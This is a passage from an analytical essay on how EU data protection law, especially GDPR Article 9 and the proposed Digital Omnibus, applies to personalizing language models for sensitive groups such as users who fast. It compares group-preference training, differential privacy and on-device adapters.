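Their main argument starts from how easily weak clues add up. Suppose again that 4% of an assistant's users observe the fast, so the odds for a random user are 1 to 24. Suppose also that ten unremarkable features of a user's messages, such as the hours she is online or the shops she mentions, are each one and a half times as common among people who fast as among everyone else. One of these features raises the probability that she fasts from 4% to about 6%. If the features are independent, all ten multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58, which raises the probability to 71%. Real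 clues overlap, so ten of them would usually raise it less, but a long chat history contains far more than ten.

None of those messages is about religion, so if a possible deduction is enough to trigger Article 9, the company cannot comply by finding and deleting the sensitive ones. The same goes for the web pages that developers use to train general models. No Article 9 exception fits material on that scale, so the broad reading seems to forbid ordinary language models. The Court's ruling on doping bans weakens this argument only a little, because harmless details can still become health data when combined.

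Moerel and Storm, in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They start with public figures, whose religion, politics and health are covered in encyclopedias and on news sites. Journalists often published these facts first, so a developer cannot always argue that the person made them public. In May 2024 a task force of European regulators said that developers should filter out special-category data during collection or delete them before training. Moerel and Storm reply that a developer could comply only by removing everyone's name, including those of presidents and kings, and that such a strict rule "essentially amounts to a ban on LLMs".

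This version of the argument is harder to answer, because a party leader's political opinions are special-category data on any reading of Article 9, with or without inference. But it covers less, because a party leader is a public figure and the 4,000 fasting users are private people. Moerel and Storm think the law should distinguish between the two, and they doubt that a developer has any legitimate interest in including a private person's data in a model's answers.

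### Purpose, context and harm

In *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), Quinn and Malgieri compare two tests for whether data is sensitive. Under a contextual test, the answer depends on what someone could deduce from the data in the circumstances, whatever the company intends. Under a purpose test, it depends on whether the company intends to reveal or infer a sensitive trait. They warn that the contextual test will cover more data as computers get better at inference, until nearly everything is "special". They favour a test based mainly on purpose, with context as a backstop.

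The decided cases suggest why a purpose test needs a backstop. A pure purpose test would still have covered Austrian Post, which deliberately estimated people's politics. It might not have covered Grindr, which sent its app's name to advertising companies to sell advertising. Grindr could say that it never intended to reveal who was gay, but its users were just as exposed as if it had. A contextual backstop would cover Grindr because anyone could foresee what the app's name implied.

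Solove goes further in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), arguing that the law should stop depending on types of data because the lists are arbitrary and inference has made their boundaries unworkable. He wants regulators to look instead at how someone uses the data and the harm or risk that results. A home address, for example, isn't on any list of special categories, but a stalker can do more damage with it than with the victim's trade union membership.

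The purpose and harm theories give different answers for personalized alignment. An assistant that plans meals around a user's fast is deliberately using her religious practice, so a purpose test would apply Article 9 to it as it would to an advertiser. Under Solove's harm theory, the company could point out that moving a tablet to the meal before dawn helps her, whereas using the same fact to raise her insurance premium would hurt her. The purpose theory therefore mostly benefits developers of general models, while developers who want to serve a religious minority according to its own values need something closer to the harm theory.

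The weakness of a harm-based rule is that harm often comes from a later use that nobody planned. The entry "observes a daytime fast" is harmless while the assistant plans meals, but it could be dangerous if hackers stole it, a government demanded it or a hostile relative opened the account. A company that assesses the risk of its own product also has an interest in finding that the risk is low, whereas Article 9 requires it to find an exception before it processes the data. Supporters of a harm-based rule can reply that legislators could ban harmful uses outright and require strong security for all personal data. That works for harms legislators can foresee, but it is less convincing for leaks, because the only sure protection against a leak is not to hold the data.

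### The search-engine case and the Cologne ruling

Supporters of a narrower rule also rely on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a Court of Justice judgment about Google from September 2019. Four people wanted Google to stop showing certain links when someone searched for their names. One link led to a newspaper article that identified a man as a public relations officer for the Church of Scientology. If Article 9 had applied to Google in full, the company would have needed an exception before it displayed any such link. The Advocate General thought that checking every page in advance was "neither possible nor desirable".

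The Court held that Article 9 applies to a search engine, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator is responsible for showing the link in a search for someone's name, not for putting the information online, and it has to check whether an exception applies when that person asks it to remove the link. Moerel and Storm would treat language models the same way. A developer would act when somebody objected to an answer about them, either blocking the answer or justifying it, for instance by the public's right to information.

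The comparison with search engines is only partly convincing. A search engine can drop a link, but a model may produce the same statement again in different words. A search engine also links to published material, whereas a model can combine harmless facts into a conclusion that nobody has published. The argument from *GC and Others* therefore applies best to sensitive facts that a model repeats and worst to those it infers.

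The Higher Regional Court of Cologne nevertheless used the judgment in an AI case on 23 May 2025. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, had asked for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. Training was due to start on 27 May. The court refused and accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest under Article 6, partly because users could object or make their posts private before the training began.

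The Cologne judges accepted that the posts would contain some special-category data under Article 9. When a user had written openly about her own religion, they applied the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. For posts about somebody else, such as a user's sick father, they followed *GC and Others* and held that the ban would take effect only once that person asked Meta to remove the data. They also counted it in Meta's favour that the company was not trying to find out sensitive facts about particular people.

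That comes close to a purpose test, but the ruling is a weak precedent. The court made only the summary examination that urgent cases allow, and it did not refer the question to the Court of Justice. Its reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the Meta judgment, under which one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset within the ban. And the father can hardly object to a post he has never seen. The ruling would help an assistant's developer even less, because its users write in private, so neither the exception for public data nor the comparison with a search engine fits.

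### The regulators' conditions for scraped data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted a limited form of the search-engine argument in July 2026. Under its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the judgment can be relevant when a developer collects "incidental and residual" special-category data, meaning data the developer did not intend to process and tried to keep out. The Board insists that this is not a general exemption.

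A developer has to show that its processing resembles a search engine's and that it doesn't process special-category data on purpose. It must also be difficult or impossible to tell in advance how much of the material is sensitive. The developer then has to take precautions at each stage. Before collection, it sets precise criteria and excludes websites that by their nature contain sensitive data. After collection, it deletes any sensitive data it finds, including when the person concerned makes a plausible request. During development, it tests whether someone could extract sensitive data from the model and filters the model's output. Once the model is in use, the developer monitors the answers and tightens the filters when sensitive data gets through.

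Suppose a developer scrapes a billion pages, 2% of which contain special-category data, and runs a filter that catches 99% of those. The filter removes 19.8 million pages and misses 200,000. The special-category data left on those 200,000 pages is "residual." Without an allowance for it, the whole project would be unlawful however good the filter was.

The precautions may also make models less useful to minorities. A careful developer would exclude sites such as a public forum where Muslims with diabetes discuss how they take their medicine during Ramadan, although a model could learn there what those people need. The model could still learn some of this from a hospital's general advice on fasting, which identifies nobody and so is not personal data.

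Lawyers have read the guidelines differently. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) emphasises that incidental collection is not automatically unlawful if a developer can demonstrate its safeguards. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the Board with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but complains that the Board's requirements do not always reflect this. This complaint has some force, because the Board expects developers to delete sensitive data immediately after collection even though it concedes that such data are hard to identify.

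The text may still change, since the EDPB took comments on it until 30 October 2026. It also covers only data that companies scrape from outside sources, so a developer that wants to train on its own users' chats or choices cannot rely on it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has been trying to change the GDPR. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, leaked in early November 2025, would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait. It would still have protected the statement "I am a Muslim", but not a list of questions about meals before dawn.

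This rule was narrower than the one the purpose theorists want, and in one respect worse. A company that deliberately worked out people's religion from their shopping records would have had a good argument that those records were outside Article 9. The people with the most to lose would often have been those who had chosen not to tell anyone about a sensitive trait. The Commission removed the change before it published its proposal on 19 November 2025.

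The published proposal instead adds an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for special-category data that remain in the development or operation of an AI system or model. The developer must take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must at least prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties. Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest under Article 6. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues for adopting both provisions.

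The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted on 10 February. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, they saw no need for Article 88c and wanted a clearer scope for the sensitive-data exception. They did support the proposed relaxations for scientific research and biometric identity checks.

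Member states then negotiated their own version in the Council of the EU, which has to agree on the law with the European Parliament. In April the Council rejected Article 88c in a compromise text, which Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described. Companies kept pressing for the article's return. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), from September, welcomes the survival of the sensitive-data exception but calls the removal of Article 88c one of the most consequential departures from the Commission's proposal. By then Ireland had taken over the Council's presidency, and noyb reported in *KI* (2026) that a leaked Irish text had revived the provision as Article 88bis.

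On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating mandate (ST-14756-2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the exception covers sensitive data only if they are incidental and residual, so a company may not collect them deliberately. A company that finds any must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The mandate leaves the definition of personal data unchanged and provides that safeguards and the right to object apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

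*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Germany had not turned against AI training. According to noyb, it had earlier proposed going further in the companies' favour. Its complaints about the final package included weak protection for trade secrets.

Parliament had not adopted a position by early December 2026, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. Rudl expects a position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments from MEPs. In June, before the Council restored the provision on legitimate interest, the civil liberties group Liberties wrote that the Council had taken on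 the defence of the GDPR's core protections and that Parliament might be more willing to cut them.

### Objections to the Council's text

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb criticizes Article 88bis and calls the Council's decision a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies could use nearly everything they have collected over decades, including old chats and data about people who were never their customers, because the law would presume that their interest in AI prevails. The safeguards the Council added refer to duties companies already have.

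Cornelißen, by contrast, reads Article 88bis as keeping the duty to weigh the company's interest against the individual's, because it refers to legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which includes that duty. This seems the better reading of the provision as Cornelißen describes it. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but a company that could cite a law written specifically to permit AI training would start from a stronger position in any dispute over the balance. The right to object may not make up for that advantage. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, commenting on the original Article 88c, describes the right as largely theoretical once a developer has trained the model.

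European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, welcomed many of the Council's deletions from the Commission's proposal. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the deleted changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research and to the rules on automated decisions. But EDRi warns in *The Digital Omnibus* that "dangerous risks remain".

The Commission's amendments on AI training have drawn criticism from the other side too. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, by White, reports that Moerel, who wants a workable rule for language models, has written that the amendments "miss the mark". Moerel and Storm's earlier argument suggests one difficulty. The exception covers residual data that nobody wants, whereas Moerel and Storm were defending the use of data that the public has good reason to look up. Developers want the politics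 of a head of government in a training set, for example, and a duty to delete them on discovery would make the model worse at answering questions about public life.

The exception could also cover too much of companies' own records. The assistant's developer could train its next model on all its users' chats and describe every mention of religion or health as incidental. Since Dash and colleagues audited ChatGPT's memory, a company can hardly claim that such messages are unexpected. A sensible limit would be foreseeability, which the Norwegian regulator applied in the Grindr case when it reasoned that a camera inside a mosque will foreseeably record people's religion. If courts accepted a lack of intent without asking what the company could foresee, companies would benefit from not examining their own data.

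### Why personalization falls outside the exception

The residual-data exception would help the developer of the general model on which a personalized assistant is built. If the filters miss a few thousand posts by identifiable people who fast, those posts would not necessarily make the model unlawful. A pooled reward model might also qualify if the company had tried to remove sensitive conversations but missed some.

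Personalization is different because the assistant works better for the fasting user only if it keeps the information about her fast and acts on it. The entry "observes a daytime fast this month" is a sensitive fact that the company has found, so the Council's mandate would require the company to delete it. A company that builds a group-conditioned model for the 4,000 goes further, because it has deliberately collected their preferences.

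Even a single answer may fall outside the exception. The Commission's text would stop a company from using residual sensitive data to produce outputs, and an assistant that moves the user's tablet to the meal before dawn is using her data that way. Cornelißen describes the Council's condition as keeping such data from appearing in outputs. A developer could argue that the new tablet times contain no reference to religion or a fast. That would strain an exception meant for residual data, since the user told the assistant about her fast so that it would take the fast into account.

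A learned user vector is the most doubtful case. The company may never have looked for religion, and it may be unable to remove information about the fast from the vector without losing her other preferences. It could then call the information residual. But the vector is useful to her partly because it makes the answers reflect the fast. Once the company tests the vector and discovers this, it has to delete the information or stop it from affecting what the assistant writes. As with the British test of intent, a company would be safer if it never checked the vector, unless regulators made such checks one of the required safeguards.

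A purpose-based Article 9 would change little for the company, since it would still be using the information about her fast deliberately. Only a rule based on how that use affects her would clearly let the assistant remember the fast without explicit consent, and neither the Commission nor the Council has proposed one.

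## The case for learning from groups instead of individuals

A developer could learn what fasting users need without studying any of its own users. It could ask 300 religiously observant volunteers to compare answers about food and medicine, train a version of the assistant on the results, and keep no record of which customers fast.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) also gives practical reasons for learning from communities. One person makes too few choices to train on reliably, fitting a model to every user is expensive, and a single model for everybody neglects minority norms. A community has enough members for random errors to cancel out, and its members still have much in common. Whether this approach also avoids Article 9 depends on what information each method needs, and about whom.

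### Predicting a group's answers from a few examples

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, added a small separate model to a language model and trained it on opinion surveys. The language model turns each survey question and possible answer into a list of numbers, x. The score y is the share of the group that chose that answer. In each training step, the small model receives m of a group's n scores and has to predict the rest. Training maximises the average, over many groups, of

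Σ log p(yᵢ | x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₘ), summed over i = m+1 to n

Training rewards the model for assigning high probability to scores it has not seen. Once trained on many groups, it can estimate a new group's views from a handful of examples without further training. A developer can then use its predictions as a reward model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 demographic groups in the United States and on people in 14 countries, using two older language models. With 15 or 20 examples from each new group, its predictions beat the next-best method's by an average of 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. For the US groups, putting the same kind of examples in an ordinary prompt produced worse predictions than giving no examples. The surveys were all in English and multiple-choice, which is very different from giving advice about tablets.

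### Matching the spread of opinion

Other researchers train the language model itself to reproduce a group's whole range of answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) describes a LoRA adapter that learns to do this from a description of the group and a survey question. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's real answers, p, and the model's, q:

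KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Suppose 70% of fasting respondents want the assistant simply to plan around the fast, and 30% want it to suggest seeing a doctor first. A model that gives the first answer 97% of the time and the second 3% of the time has a penalty of 0.46. With p and q swapped, as in the first training phase of *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025), the penalty is only 0.25. The first version therefore does more to stop the model from giving the second answer too rarely.

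Training of this kind helps fairly consistently. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports gains across datasets and models, even from simple methods. But *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that trained models generalize better to new countries than to new questions. A model trained on survey answers about meals during a fast may therefore not have learned what the same people want to hear about medicine.

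Lin and Wei tested 17 models on 6,919 Reddit communities. When shown a community's profile and about four comments, the best model picked the community's favourite comment 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Protecting the worst-served group

A model can predict a minority's views accurately and still serve that minority badly if training gives it little weight. According to Halpern and colleagues, researchers usually cluster annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices and fit a reward model to each cluster. They then have to decide how to combine the rewards.

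Chakraborty and colleagues maximise the score of whichever group is worst off:

choose the policy π that maximises minᵤ Fᵤ(π)

Here Fᵤ(π) is group u's reward from the chat model's policy π. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and adjusts the model in that group's favour. In one test with simulated users, ordinary training used equal numbers from two groups. Judged by the second group's standards, the resulting answers beat the original model's 52% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 45%. The max-min model reached 60% for the second group and 57.5% for the first. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little, and *MPO* (2025) describes max-min training as unstable and requiring a lot of computation.

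Max-min training gives everyone the same model, so the developer does not need to know who fasts. For a question about when to take tablets, it would favour an answer useful to both groups, such as "with breakfast and dinner or, if you are fasting, with the meals before dawn and after sunset". But no single answer about life after death will satisfy both a biologist and a believer. Max-min training also lets a very small group that dislikes every available answer determine the result for everyone.

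Newer methods give developers more control. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) shows how to maximise the benefit to the target population while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum level of benefit. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) covers the earlier choice of whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. Its method lets developers give some groups more weight, and includes max-min as an extreme case.

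Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's result with the best result a fixed policy could have achieved for that group. They allow groups to overlap, since a user may be a Muslim, a parent and a night worker. With ten such groups, training a separate model for every combination could mean training 1,024 models. Their algorithm instead keeps one candidate policy per group, answers each user with a mixture of the policies for her groups, and updates those policies after she makes a choice. It requires only one choice from each participant.

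They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. The worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction that its best fixed policy would have provided, compared with 78% under standard pooled training, which serves everyone the same mixture. Choosing coffees at random achieved 89%, so pooled training was worse for that group than no training.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. If people have a 98% chance of choosing an answer they love over one they have no use for, a group could get as little as 48% of its benchmark, even with unlimited data. In the coffee study, the worst-served group got about 91% at that setting.

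Brodkey and colleagues also give a simple example of why it helps to know a user's group. If half of users value only answer A and the other half value only answer B, any policy that ignores group membership satisfies half of them on average, while one that uses it can satisfy everyone. Their algorithm therefore needs to know each person's groups both during training and when it answers.

### Learning without group labels

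Developers often lack this information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even finding the best single policy may require labels that are missing in practice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid labels by training a small set of reward models that together reproduce the split in annotators' preferences. If 30% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 30% of the total weight should score A higher. The developer can train a chat model on each reward model and let users pick one.

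This method does not try to reconstruct the groups behind the votes, which pairwise choices cannot in general reveal. It can also overlook a small group. Suppose the 4% of users who fast always disagree with everyone else about meal times. A set of reward models that leaves them out is off by 0.04 on those questions, a squared error of 0.0016. A developer aiming for an average squared error below 0.01 could omit the fasting users and still meet its target.

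*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also works without labels. Its method guarantees each group's favourite answer a probability linked to the group's share of the population, and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But with a 4% share, the fasting users might see their preferred answer only about one time in 25.

### The World Values Survey privacy study

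Survey data about religion and politics is sensitive even when the developer uses only averages. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) tested how much accuracy a model loses when its developer adds formal privacy protection. They used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 120 societies about their beliefs.

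Qi and colleagues took 94 questions, had a language model reword each one 20 times, and divided the 1,880 results into 1,500 training items and 380 test items, keeping all versions of a question in the same set. The model had to predict the respondents' median answer. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one item of data, here a single training label, can change the result. Smaller values of its parameter ε give stronger protection.

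They compared three mechanisms. Randomized response calculates the median answer and sometimes replaces it with another answer chosen at random. The exponential mechanism draws a label at random, favouring the answers that more respondents gave. DP-SGD leaves the labels unchanged but caps each example's influence on the model's weights and adds noise to every update. The table shows the lowest average error for Qwen3.5-9B, as a fraction of the answer scale.

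| Mechanism | Lowest error | ε at that error |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 0.0917 | None |
| Randomized response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | About 513 |

Randomized response appears to have no drawback, but at an ε of 16 it protects almost nothing. Qi and colleagues calculate that for a question with four answers, it changes fewer than one of the 1,500 labels on average even at a stricter ε of 9. The exponential mechanism's result may be due less to privacy protection than to its tendency to select the most common answer, which was a worse training label than the median even without that protection.

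Their second test, on a survey of opinion in different countries, is more informative. The original model's similarity to human answers was 0.686, and training without protection raised it to 0.843. Randomized response with weaker protection (an ε of 5) reached 0.836, which keeps about 95% of the improvement. With stronger protection (an ε of 1), it reached only 0.748, which keeps about 40%.

Randomized response adds noise to hide a group's median answer, even though the developer wants the model to learn that median and one respondent among hundreds rarely affects it. The exponential mechanism bases its noise on the effect of one person's answer, but only for one question at a time. For someone who answered all 94 questions, the guarantee is 94 times looser.

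### Collecting answers and training on averages

European law applies different rules to such a project when the developer collects people's answers, when it trains a model on them, and when it decides which model a user gets. The methods differ in what they need at the last two stages.

| Method | What training uses | What the system needs to answer a user |
|---|---|---|
| Group Preference Optimization | A group's average survey answers | Which group's examples to load |
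| Matching survey answers | A group's average survey answers | A description of the user's group |
| Max-min training | Several choices from each participant | Nothing about the user |
| The algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues | One choice and the group memberships of each participant | The user's group memberships |
| Pairwise calibration | The share of annotators who prefer each answer | Nothing, or the user's choice of version |

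Collecting the answers clearly falls under Article 9 if the developer can identify the volunteers, because joining a panel of people who fast reveals a religious practice. Explicit consent is much easier to obtain from volunteers than from users, because the developer can describe one specific purpose in advance and volunteers lose nothing by refusing. A mosque could pass on the invitation, so the developer would learn the names of only those who accepted. The developer could also run a truly anonymous survey, since the GDPR does not cover information from which nobody can reasonably identify a person.

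A developer can learn from a community without asking its members. Lin and Wei built their community profiles from popular Reddit posts. A company that did the same with a religious forum would be processing special-category data about people who had not volunteered, and the European Data Protection Board expects developers to keep such sites out of scraped training data.

Training on averages is the easiest stage to defend. The statement that 84% of 300 volunteers preferred an answer that respects the fast is not personal data about any of them. Calculating the average involves processing their answers, so their consent has to cover it. The developer should tell volunteers at the start that once it destroys their individual answers, they will have no data left to withdraw.

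Some group methods never reach that point because they train on individual records. Max-min clustering requires data on which choices came from the same person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a jury of simulated annotators who represent the population. To build it, a developer fits a list of weights to each real annotator's choices. Each list is that annotator's preference profile, and if the developer can link it to her, it raises the same questions as a user's vector.

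### Deciding which version a user gets

A developer that has trained a "fasting" version of its assistant on anonymous averages still has to decide who gets it. Assigning that version to an account records a presumed religious practice, so Article 9 applies, as it did in the Austrian Post case. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that providers could learn about users from custom instructions, settings and persistent memory, but learning from groups was supposed to make those records unnecessary.

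Automatic routing has the same problem. *MiCRo* (2025) describes a system that learns several reward models without group labels and then adjusts their mixture to the prompt and the user. If the company calculates the mixture from one question and deletes it after answering, it keeps no lasting profile, but it has still processed whatever the question reveals. Saving the mixture for later use would give the company a user vector.

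The company can avoid choosing a model for each user by giving everyone a single model, such as a max-min one, or by letting users choose. If every user sees the same menu, with a standard version and one for "meals before dawn and after sunset", the company doesn't have to guess anyone's religion. A user's choice can also count as explicit consent if the company warns her beside the option that choosing it may reveal her religion and meets the other conditions for consent.

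A user's choice of version is still sensitive if the company stores it, just as having a Grindr account was. The company could reduce the risk by asking at the start of each conversation and deleting the answer afterwards. Describing each version neutrally also helps. If 3,000 people who fast and 3,000 night workers choose the same version, the choice alone gives only a 50% probability that a user fasts, and the night workers get a useful product too. But a menu serves only users who find it and whose group the developer has thought of.

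### A religious body or union with its own model

A community could also run the assistant itself. Article 9(2)(d) of the GDPR permits non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim to process special-category data without explicit consent. The processing must be part of the body's legitimate activities and have appropriate safeguards. It may cover only members, former members and people in regular contact with the body about its purposes. The body may not disclose the data to outsiders without the consent of the people concerned.

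Suppose an association of mosques offers its members an assistant for questions about religious observance. The association could record that a member fasts, and probably train an adapter on members' questions, provided it also has a legal basis under Article 6, such as legitimate interests. It would have the technical means, since it could adapt an open-weight model, and Zhao and colleagues needed only 15 or 20 examples per group.

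The conditions are still restrictive. The exception covers more than data about belief, but keeping a file of members' prescriptions would be harder to defend as a religious activity than recording who fasts. A member may also ask about a relative who has never had contact with the association, and the exception does not cover that relative. A hosting company that only follows the association's instructions is probably acceptable. If an AI company is allowed to use the chats to improve its own products, the association is disclosing members' data outside and needs their consent. The safest arrangement is to run the model on the association's own computers. The association should also keep any adapter trained on identifiable chats to itself, because the adapter might reveal what members wrote.

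A commercial developer that sells a "Muslim assistant" can't use the exception, because the developer is not a non-profit body with a religious aim. An association of people with diabetes can't use it either, because health is not among the listed aims. Some of the 4,000 fasting users will not belong to a mosque, and others would rather not let their mosque know what they ask.

The association could still help those people by surveying its members, publishing only averages, and letting a general developer build a version that anyone can choose. Members' individual answers would stay inside the association, and the developer would need Article 9 consent only from users who let it remember that they chose that version.

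### Small groups and hidden dissent

Averages can expose people when a group is small. Suppose an association reports that 13 of its 20 members want the assistant to discourage fasting during illness. One member leaves, and the next report says 12 of 19. Anyone who knows who left can tell that she wanted the assistant to discourage it. A developer can reduce this risk by setting a minimum group size, by not publishing a new average after a small change in membership, and by adding noise. But these precautions remove the most information about the groups that have the least data. Lin and Wei found that models were already less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers.

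A panel can include more people from a small group than a random sample of a company's own user records would. If the developer samples 10,000 users at random, only about 400 will fast, and under the formula of Brodkey and colleagues, the main part of the error limit for that group is five times as large as for the whole population. A developer that recruits volunteers can invite as many people who fast as people who don't. This works for a religion with millions of followers, but a congregation of 40 is too small.

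Averages also hide disagreement. Some of the 4,000 fasting users may have diabetes and want firm advice not to fast, while others may find it insulting. Halpern and colleagues point out in their work on calibrated rewards that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* also warns that demographics give a narrow view of people. How well a group label predicts what an individual wants is a separate empirical question.

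Supporters can reply that several of these methods preserve disagreement by matching the full range of answers or letting people belong to several groups. Models are still poor at this. In Lin and Wei's test, the best correlation between a model's ranking of the options and the community's was only 0.17 (1 is perfect agreement). In Qi and colleagues' second test, models with weak privacy protection gave their top answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the people surveyed. Strong protection lowered it to below 0.51. Qi and colleagues think this preserves diversity better, but it is also below the human figure and may partly reflect the added noise.

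Dividing the 4,000 into people with diabetes, converts and parents shows more accurately what they want, but it also makes each group smaller and its members easier to identify. The developer can offer two or three versions of the fasting assistant, each based on a panel large enough to make its members hard to identify, and let users choose a version and correct it in conversation.

### Harm to the group itself

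A model of a community's views can harm people who never took part in the survey. Suppose 70% of the volunteers say they would keep fasting against a doctor's advice. An insurer could use that figure to raise prices in districts where many Muslims live. The survey no longer holds any personal data that the volunteers could ask to have erased, and it never held any about the people paying more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse models tailored to a group to persuade its members to act unethically.

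Qi and colleagues cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi's work on group privacy, the idea that a group can have a privacy interest of its own. By attacking a model without privacy protection, they show that someone with access to its weights has a good chance of telling which region a set of survey answers came from. Lin and Wei's results point to a similar risk, that a model that has learned how a community talks can help someone recognise its members. GPT-4o identified which of several communities had produced a pattern of preferences 84% of the time, and it did nearly as well from the text of the posts and comments alone.

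Individual rights cover part of this. If the insurer applies the figure to a named customer because it presumes she is Muslim, it is processing data about her religion and needs an Article 9 exception. If it raises the price for a whole district without recording anyone's presumed religion, Article 9 is much harder to apply, and anti-discrimination law may be a better remedy. The World Values Survey and similar polls already publish group averages on broad questions about belief, so a model adds less new risk there than it first appears to. But a developer's own panel will ask more intimate questions, about illness, sex or doubts about the faith.

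A community could ask for a say before anyone builds a model of it, for example through an agreement that bars the developer from using the survey for insurance or advertising. But it is hard to decide who may sign for the community. The leaders of a mosque association might not represent members who doubt or break the fast, and if the leaders had a veto, those members would get a model built for the majority. A developer can consult the association about permitted uses and still recruit volunteers independently, so that the leaders do not choose which members take part.

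## The case for keeping personal data on the user's device

A company that builds a group model from volunteers' answers still has to match it to the right users, and if the company matches accounts to groups itself, it ends up with a list of who fasts. The user's own phone could do the matching instead. Supporters argue that good system design can achieve much of what Article 9 is for. If the record of a user's fast never leaves her phone, the company can't sell it, lose it to hackers or hand it to a government, even if new owners later change the privacy policy.

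Data protection authorities see some merit in keeping personal data on the device. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) describes federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their own data and send back only the updates. It concludes that this reduces privacy risks because the raw data stay where they are. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), adds that keeping data local limits the damage from large breaches. To steal 100,000 profiles, a thief would have to break into 100,000 phones rather than one server.

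Local storage protects users less well from people who have access to the phone. A teenager who has privately changed religion may have more to fear from a parent who knows the passcode than from a company's database.

### An adapter small enough for a phone

In the simplest local system, a text file on the phone contains a line such as "observes a daytime fast this month", and the software adds this text to each prompt for a model on the same phone. The phone can also train an adapter on the user's choices without writing anything readable.

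A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of weights that transform the numbers representing the text. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. Low-rank adaptation leaves this matrix, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as W. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so it can adjust every weight, but only through combinations of eight patterns. The number of patterns is the adapter's rank. A low rank is often enough because the large model can already write about fasting and only has to learn when this user wants it to.

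Suppose the model has 128 matrices of this size. A rank-8 adapter for all of them has about 8.4 million weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 17 MB, roughly as much as a few photographs. When the user picks an answer that respects her fast, the phone changes A and B slightly to make that choice more likely under the Bradley–Terry formula. If she later changes her mind, she can delete the adapter without the company having to retrain a model.

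The phone still has to hold the large model. At four bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights needs 1.5 GB, which a recent phone can store, but a model with a trillion weights would need 500 GB. A user who wants a model of that size has to send her questions to a data centre. If the phone attaches her profile to each question, the company receives the information about her fasting.

Sometimes the phone and the server can divide the work. Suppose a user who is fasting has to take a tablet with food twice a day. The phone sends the server a question about when to take the tablet, without mentioning the fast. The server returns instructions to take it with two meals, along with how far apart the meals should be. A small model on the phone then turns this into times before dawn and after sunset. This works when the fast only changes the last step. If a user with diabetes asks whether she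 can fast safely on insulin, the larger model on the server needs information about the fast from the start. Strict local processing may therefore give her a worse answer to a question where a mistake could hurt her.

### Training together without sharing choices

A personal adapter learns from one user's choices, and most users make few of them. The 4,000 fasting users would get a better assistant if their phones could train a shared model, which federated preference learning lets them do in repeated rounds.

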